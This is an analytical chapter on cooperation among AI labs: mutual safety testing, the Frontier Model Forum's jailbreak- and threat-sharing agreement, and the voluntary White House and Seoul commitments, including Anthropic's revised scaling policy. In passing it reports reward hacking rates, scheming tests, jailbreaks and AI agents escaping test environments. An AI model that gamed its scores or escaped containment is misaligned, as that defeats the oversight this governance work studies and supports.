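Zaremba argued for making such tests normal practice. He told Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, that this kind of collaboration mattered more now that AI had entered a "consequential" stage of development. iAfrica reported that Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, also hoped it would become a "regular practice", and that both labs wanted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to take a similar approach. Anthropic was less ambitious in its own report, which Carlini co-wrote.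 It expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. It said that publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers for less effort.

The two companies were also in a commercial dispute. Earlier in August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use in training GPT models, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Engadget's coverage. The joint publication still went ahead, but the dispute shows how easily a lab can end this kind of testing by withdrawing its rival's access.

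A binding contract would have offered more protection, and the labs apparently came close to signing one. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had held talks before that summer's security incidents. Their lawyers had discussed the terms earlier in the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story. Each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The contract would have made the 2025 arrangement more durable but would not have let either lab see much more of the other's models.

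Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* describe the negotiations as ongoing. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* relays a claim that the labs abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The claim is third-hand, but it fits The Information's word "neared" better than ongoing talks do. There is no known second published exercise between the two labs, and no other lab is known to have joined them.

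Ehsan suggests two obstacles but does not show that either stopped the deal. First, a rival with access to a model could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, which may be why the draft terms ruled out keeping data. Second, a competitor's written warning about a danger could become evidence against a lab in court if the lab released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed cross-testing, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". That liability would make a breach expensive, which encourages cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep the rival out. A rule that applied to every lab would remove the advantage of refusing.

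Outside organisations have since taken over part of the work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan compared leading models on 17 criteria in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the tracker's results for reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison covers xAI and Google, which the 2025 exercise left out, and does not depend on cooperation between two competitors.

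Outsiders can test unreleased models only if the lab gives them access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four independent organisations this access, including to source code and training data. None of the four was a rival lab, but one, Apollo Research, had helped design the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Claude.

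## The Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic arranged their 2025 tests between themselves. They also belong to a permanent organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 on sharing information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement sets written rules for private contact between labs, listing approved topics and limiting how a company may use what it learns. The Forum reports that these exchanges have improved its members' safety measures, but it has not published figures showing by how much.

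### Founding, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Its stated aims then included using AI to address society's biggest challenges (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). The three mandates in its *Our mission* are narrower: to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe risks to the public, especially advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

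Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* runs to July 2026 and shows no new members since. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee on 4 June, lists the same six members. Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members.

A developer several months behind the leaders can still meet the Forum's technical requirement for membership, because the Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap is right, the best open-weight developers meet this requirement. The other conditions may be harder to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in 2024, required companies to acknowledge publicly that frontier models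 pose risks, to publish guidelines for managing those risks, and to show that their safety reviews could delay or stop a release. Members also had to fund the Forum's work for at least three years. These criteria don't show whether xAI chose to stay out or failed to qualify.

Member companies fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board with one representative from each company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six representatives, most with job titles in policy or public affairs. The Forum's *Our purpose* records that the founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the annual report lists only the company representatives. Revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member in the second year. That is enough to host meetings, write guidance and run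 a secure channel, but it would pay for little testing of members' models by the Forum itself.

### What the members agreed to share

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum asked it in July 2023 to set up a secure way to share information, and the members signed their agreement 20 months later. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, technical experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year of that time deciding what rivals could tell each other and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the Forum tried a simpler approach, helping to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious use of its models.

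Members can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A threat is an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so a lab might share the internet addresses that hackers used when they tried to steal a model. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a lab might warn the others that its newest model had broken into a simulated company network without human help.

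Each company decides what to send, because the agreement permits sharing but does not require it. The Forum supplies the legal terms and the secure channel, and only members can take part. It has published summaries of the agreement but not the text, so outsiders don't know whether a warning goes to all five other members or only to those the sender chooses. The summaries also don't include a deadline for passing on a warning.

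The company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine permitted uses, including writing new tests, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. This limit matters most for capabilities of concern. Suppose lab A tells lab B that an unusual training method made its model much better at hacking. B may use the information to design a hacking test, but its engineers will also know that the method works, and no rule can remove that knowledge. A lab may therefore hold back the discoveries that its rivals most need to hear about.

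Many safety problems fall outside the agreement. Sycophancy, for example, does not clearly belong to any of the three categories. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment, the agreement may cover only part of the incident. The Forum includes "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern, so a lab could probably report what the agent did. But if the agent escaped through a fault in ordinary software, that fault is not a flaw in a frontier model, even though the other labs may use the same software. The categories also do not cover release dates or plans to slow development.

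A voluntary exchange creates another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each member has a reason to take more than it gives. Suppose a lab that sends a warning loses 2 points, in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five labs gains 1. If all six labs send one warning, each gains 5 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A lab that withholds its warning while the others send theirs gains 5.

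As in the repeated race described earlier, the prospect of future rounds can give a lab a reason to share what it finds. If the other five labs would permanently stop sharing with a lab that held back, that lab does better by sharing as long as the chance of another round is above 40%. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years should easily meet this condition. However, withholding is hard to detect, because a lab that has found a jailbreak and kept quiet looks exactly like one that has found nothing.

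### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

The May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Suppose criminals find a jailbreak for lab A's model and use it to break into a hospital's computers. Incident response is the work A's staff do to block the criminals' accounts, repair the safeguard and look for other victims. Incident reporting is notifying the authorities, which A must do by a set deadline if the law treats the break-in as a reportable incident. Information sharing is sending the jailbreak to other labs so that they can try it on their own models. A may do this after the attack, but could have done it before any attack if its own testers had found the jailbreak first.

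The Forum keeps these apart mainly because fear of legal consequences discourages openness. If a company had to report to a regulator every near miss it told a rival about, its lawyers would advise staff to tell rivals less. The Forum therefore wants reporting laws to define incidents narrowly and leave near misses to voluntary channels. It also argues that a very broad definition would overwhelm regulators with minor reports, and that very short deadlines would make companies report before they understood what had happened.

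These concerns are reasonable, but the members also have an interest in the conclusion, because they would have to file the reports. The Forum recommends that companies subject to a reporting duty help define what counts as an incident. Under its approach, a government would learn about near misses only if a lab chose to mention them, even though near misses are often the best early evidence that a company's precautions are failing. A law could protect voluntary exchanges between labs and still require each lab to regularly summarize its near misses for a regulator. That would preserve most of the openness the Forum wants without making the regulator depend on a lab's goodwill.

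The Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, as it explained in slides of the same title (2026) at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, two days after the brief came out. A warning sent through its channel therefore does not fulfil a lab's legal duty to inform the authorities.

### What members have exchanged

The most specific public account of the channel's use is the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026. According to the Forum, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a nurse or someone planning an attack could ask how a virus spreads. Labs that compare how they handle such prompts can find out whether one of them is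 answering questions that the others consider too dangerous.

A lab can use another lab's jailbreaks to find weaknesses in its own model. Suppose lab A has 200 jailbreaks that work on its own model, and 10% of them also work on lab B's. By running all 200, B would find 20 weaknesses in a day that its own testers might have taken months to discover. If B already knew about 15 of them, it would still learn of five new ones. The benefit depends on how similar the models' weaknesses are, which the Forum has not disclosed.

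In May 2026 the Forum went further and claimed that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not identify an improvement, a company or a date. Meserole confirmed in testimony the following month that all six members had signed the agreement and that the private channel was operating, but he gave no example of a warning that had led to a fix. The Forum has released no figures on how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them or how many flaws they fixed as a result.

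The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* cites the security risks of publication, which justify secrecy about individual flaws but not about totals. If the Forum announced, for example, that members had exchanged 40 warnings in a year, that half had arrived within three days of discovery, and that 25 had led to a repair, outsiders would learn how much the channel was used without attackers learning anything useful. Outsiders would still be relying on the companies' own counts, but an auditor could check those without publishing the flaws.

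The channel is hard for outsiders to judge, as an episode in June 2026 shows. Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, went offline within days of its launch after the US government reportedly intervened over its hacking abilities. Amazon had supposedly found a jailbreak in the model, although Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* cautioned a week later that nobody outside knew how serious it was, or even whether it was a jailbreak. Both companies belong to the Forum, and the agreement covers flaws that one member finds in another's model, but it is not known whether Amazon used the channel to warn Anthropic. The same question arises for the AI agents that escaped that summer, which a later section discusses.

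### Sharing signs of model copying

The Forum's best-known use concerns competitors who copy its members' models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The labs call it adversarial when another company collects a model's answers on a large scale in breach of the model's terms of service.

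Sharing information could make such copying easier to detect. Suppose a company opens thousands of accounts with lab A, and each account asks too few questions to look suspicious. Lab A eventually notices that they all use the same unusual wording and the same few payment cards. If it passes these details to labs B and C, they can search for the same pattern and may find it much sooner than they would have on their own. Bloomberg Law's report does not include the number of accounts the labs have found this way.

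In his testimony, Meserole presented distillation as a security problem. The student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so even if the original refuses to help hackers, the copy may help them. If the student is released openly, anyone can use it and no company can cut off their access. Meserole also warned that foreign governments could use copied models against the United States. In his view, efforts to protect essential services such as power and water will fail unless the country also deals with distillation.

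The labs have an equally clear commercial motive. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes them as protecting their "commercial edge" against Chinese rivals that can train similar models at a much lower price. The two motives are compatible, since a lab whose model is copied can lose both revenue and control over its safeguards. But the case is weak evidence about cooperation on safety in general, because all three labs gain from stopping an outside competitor and none has to give up sales to do it. Sharing a warning is a much harder choice when it would embarrass the lab that sends it or delay that lab's next release.

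It is also unclear how well this activity fits the agreement. Large-scale copying could count as unauthorised access to a model, and so as a threat under the Forum's definition. But members may use shared information only for safety and security, and blocking an account protects a lab's income as well as its safeguards. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. His request suggests that the labs' lawyers are not entirely sure where the limits are.

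### Guidance, a rating scale and research grants

Most of the Forum's visible work consists of documents. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from measuring the computing power used in training to arranging outside assessments. A January 2026 brief covered chain-of-thought monitorability, six months after researchers from several labs published a position paper on it.

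Some of this guidance comes from the Forum's working group on biological risks, which met "bi-monthly" (either twice a month or every two months) with experts from inside and outside the member companies. These meetings led to a proposal in March 2025 for three levels of disclosure. Labs would publish some results of biological safety tests, show others only to trusted experts and keep the most dangerous details to themselves. This handles the problem of private sharing more carefully than publishing everything or nothing would. A second brief, in May 2025, described an emerging agreement among companies on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

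The Forum's effect on the labs' conduct is hard to isolate. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member has published a frontier safety policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum helped work out what such policies should contain, and claims a "key role" in pioneering them. But the policies also follow from promises that AI companies made to governments at the 2024 Seoul summit, so the members might have written them without the Forum.

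A shared way to rate jailbreaks may prove more useful in daily work. After the Fable episode, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale that it had been developing with partners in its cybersecurity programme. By late November 2026, the Forum had published the first version of its own scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone could discover it. A short, reusable prompt that lets a beginner break into company networks should score high, while a trick that makes a model write a harmless insult should score low.

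Without such a scale, one lab might describe a flaw as critical while another puts it at the bottom of its list. The scale helps only if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores, and the Forum planned further tests to check this. The Forum also invited public comments until 21 December 2026. Representatives of five members praised the scale in the announcement. Meta was the only member whose representative did not, but this does not show that it opposed the scale or had left the Forum.

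The Forum also helps fund outside research. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023, is a $12 million pool from the four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the individual donor Jaan Tallinn. In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour in AI. In the second, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, but the Forum reports a total of more than $10 million and does not itemise the rest.

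One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions test whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research, often from a photograph or microscope image. This skill is more worrying than reciting textbook facts, because laboratory work often fails through small practical mistakes that textbooks do not mention. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so many people outside the Forum's membership can learn from it. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the time of the annual report, it had not released them because a review of whether they could help an attacker was still under way.

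The Meridian Institute, an outside body, originally managed the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, which AI companies finance and oversee, now manages grants for research into the dangers of those companies' products. That does not mean the research is biased, and work like the virology test could make a member's model look dangerous. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise those companies. The Forum could reduce this concern by letting independent reviewers choose the recipients.

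### Enforcement and the people left out

The Forum has little power over its members. Its published criteria explain how a company can join but include no penalty for one that later neglects safety. The summaries of the sharing agreement contain no penalty for a company that withholds a warning or misuses one. In the terms used earlier, q and F are close to zero, as far as outsiders can see. The Forum can still raise p, the labs' trust in one another, but it is not a self-regulatory body like the one three of its members are planning, according to The Information.

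The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear punishment, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. This is a good argument against penalising a lab for the contents of a warning it shares, but it does not justify the lack of a public penalty for a lab that uses a rival's warning for commercial gain. A credible penalty for such misuse would make honest members more willing to share.

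A related criticism is that the Forum serves its members' political interests. It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. But he also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. He may well be right about that, but his advice would also preserve the position of the Forum, which he runs, and of channels that companies use only when they want to.

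Independent researchers have no access to the members' channel, even though they find many of the flaws it is meant to cover. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that developers often offer no clear way to send a jailbreak to the right team. Its authors had to contact people they knew at the companies, which most researchers can't do. Reporting a jailbreak that works on several labs' models is especially awkward, since the finder may have to approach each lab separately. The Forum could help by accepting such reports and passing them to every member, with little change to its existing system.

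Governments and the likely victims of an attack are also outside the channel. Meserole compared the Forum's work with information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in an industry such as banking warn each other about cyberattacks, and described the Forum's channel as a complement to theirs. But an ISAC's members are usually potential victims themselves, so its warnings reach the people who need to defend against the attack. If an AI lab learns that a jailbreak helps criminals attack water companies, it can use the Forum's channel to alert other labs, which can then fix their models, but the water companies may hear nothing. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy and healthcare as particularly exposed.

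The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments and other interested groups. Nearly three years later, Meserole told Congress that policymakers' awareness of the trend in AI hacking abilities was still "relatively low", although the trend had been visible for some time. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies first, and in May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

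## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

Leading AI companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. One was to set up or join a body like the Frontier Model Forum, which its founders announced five days after making the promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish rules for handling severe risks, including what they would do if they could not contain those risks. Most of them published something, but it is less clear that the rules would stop a company that wanted to go ahead despite the risks. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its own rules.

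### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies made the first commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published on 12 September, lists the next eight: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

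The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all the commitments. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having their own staff and outside experts attack the models to find faults. They would check especially whether a model could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and whether it could copy itself. They also agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

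The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The companies would give access only to staff whose jobs required it and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak the weights. They would also publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests, limitations and red-teaming results. The remaining promises concerned rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer.

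The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having to test it or report on it under the commitments. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which better suited signatories that had never led the field.

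The companies said they would start immediately, but they set no completion dates, and nobody was assigned to check whether they kept their commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted the same day that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Biden administration intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

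### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 363, or about 76%. Two people awarding points at random, at the average rate, would have agreed on about 50%, so the vague wording of the promises left a lot to judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

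The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum admitted only companies that already published safety guidelines, so this gap doesn't show that membership improves conduct. The seven original signatories also outscored the eight that joined in September, by 69% to 45%, but this largely reflects the same six high scores, since all six Forum members were original signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

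Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies got no points for it, and no company got all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits the rest of their data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points, so the other two companies that scored must have got one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

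The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half of them scored zero. This result is harder to excuse than the one on model weights, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, but a reward works only if people know about it.

Nine companies showed that they exchanged information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the institute, although it was unclear whether members discussed risks there. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies that had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list. Every company reported what its models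 could do, which also helps advertise them.

A low score can mean that a company broke a promise or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. Apart from the model reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. Scores can also be too high. Labelling images and sound was worth four points, or 13% of the total, and companies that made neither could get full marks for it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

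Wang and colleagues also did not compare the companies' conduct with what it had been before July 2023, so a company that had red-teamed its models for years would earn the point without changing anything. They suspect that the original signatories did well because the promises suited the way they already worked. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months. Such reports would be most useful if they separated new measures from old ones.

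### What the Seoul commitments added

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by 16 companies, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine of the companies had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, making 20. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had not joined.

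Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy, by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how it would test whether a model was approaching that level, and set out what it would do if the model reached it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

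Suppose a lab sets its threshold at a model that could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Pre-release tests show that its new model can do this. The lab adds filters that block such answers, then pays experts to try to get past them. The lab can release the model if the experts fail, but if they keep getting past the filters, it has to hold the model back until it finds a safeguard that works.

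The lab controls almost every step of this procedure. It chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough. Under the Seoul text, it should take advice from governments and other trusted parties where appropriate, but none of them can overrule it. It may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It may change its approach as long as it publicly explains why.

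### Who published a policy

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of these policies. It proposed such policies in 2023, so it isn't neutral about their value, but anyone can check its count. The table combines an early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with the December 2025 version.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (as a draft) |
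| Published later in 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a policy. Nvidia's delay is easy to excuse because it had signed only days before the deadline. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not fully kept the promise ten months after the deadline. The commitments contained no penalty for failing to keep it.

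The total had not changed by March 2026, when Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted Anthropic and 11 others. Both work at GovAI, which researches AI governance. The number may have risen since, because some developers are now legally required to publish.

### How similar the policies became

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies. All describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Fewer include provisions that could stop a company from developing or releasing a product. Nine define dangerous levels of capability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

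In December 2025, only six companies, fewer than a third of the Seoul signatories, had all three of these elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, so the rest did not necessarily break their commitments on that point. But it is hard to see how a company could keep its promise to stop without first deciding when it would.

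Some of the leading developers' thresholds are very similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each set one at the point where a model gives people with a basic scientific or technical education significant help in making known biological or chemical weapons. This similarity makes the labs easier to compare and gives them a shared vocabulary for warnings.

The choice of baseline can still make similar thresholds very different in practice. OpenAI compares the help its model gives with the tools available in 2021, so its threshold doesn't move when competitors release new models. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally helpful model, Meta could conclude that its own added nothing unique and release it too. If each lab reasoned this way about earlier releases, dangerous models could spread without any lab crossing its threshold.

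### Whether the pledges changed what labs do

The Seoul deadline probably made companies publish safety policies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its list had grown to 11 by early 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published one, so this promise was much easier to enforce through embarrassment than the vaguer ones made to the White House. However, publication doesn't show that a lab has changed its behavior, because a policy can merely describe what the lab already does.

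Anthropic's policy, first published eight months before Seoul, offers better evidence of changed conduct. It required stricter protections, called ASL-3, once a model might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that this requirement pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. The company switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It also reports that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. The evidence about Anthropic's motives comes mainly from Anthropic itself, but its account is plausible. Building the classifiers took effort, and the policy tied them to a product launch, which gave staff a reason to finish them.

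Anthropic also loosened the same policy when it had trouble meeting it. In October 2024, it admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and neither was large, but a company that can rewrite its own rules will be tempted to do so just when they become hard to meet.

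### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept the existing ASL-3 protections as a commitment, while security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing model weights became a recommendation.

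Its main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the games described at the start, the lab that is careful alone likewise gets the worst payoff. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation and was preparing for it.

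Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to use. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

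Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its thresholds, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that would double the pace of AI progress. A sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models approached it. In its defence, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting for the threshold to require one.

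Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that it was easy to get a different impression. The exception had also widened over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. By the second version, it applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added similar exceptions to their policies in 2025, so labs had begun loosening their commitments well before Anthropic removed its pledge.

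Anthropic still promises to delay in one narrow case. If it develops AI that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold back until it has a strong case that the model is safe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause in other circumstances.

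Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with published goals for its safety work and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its own staff use. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it goes ahead because competitors pose similar risks.

### What critics make of the change

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for Anthropic to be open about its limits than to retain a pledge it would probably break, and they value the risk reports. But they also think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Admitting the danger in a report and then justifying the release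 would attract much less attention. A real pause would also have been convincing evidence that Anthropic believed its own warnings.

They are more worried that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their policies without adding new reports of their own. They also object that Anthropic still evaluates its own work. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model above the research-automation threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge the risk, and Anthropic's leaders decide whether a report meets those conditions. An April 2026 update partly addressed this objection by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, to request an outside review at any time.

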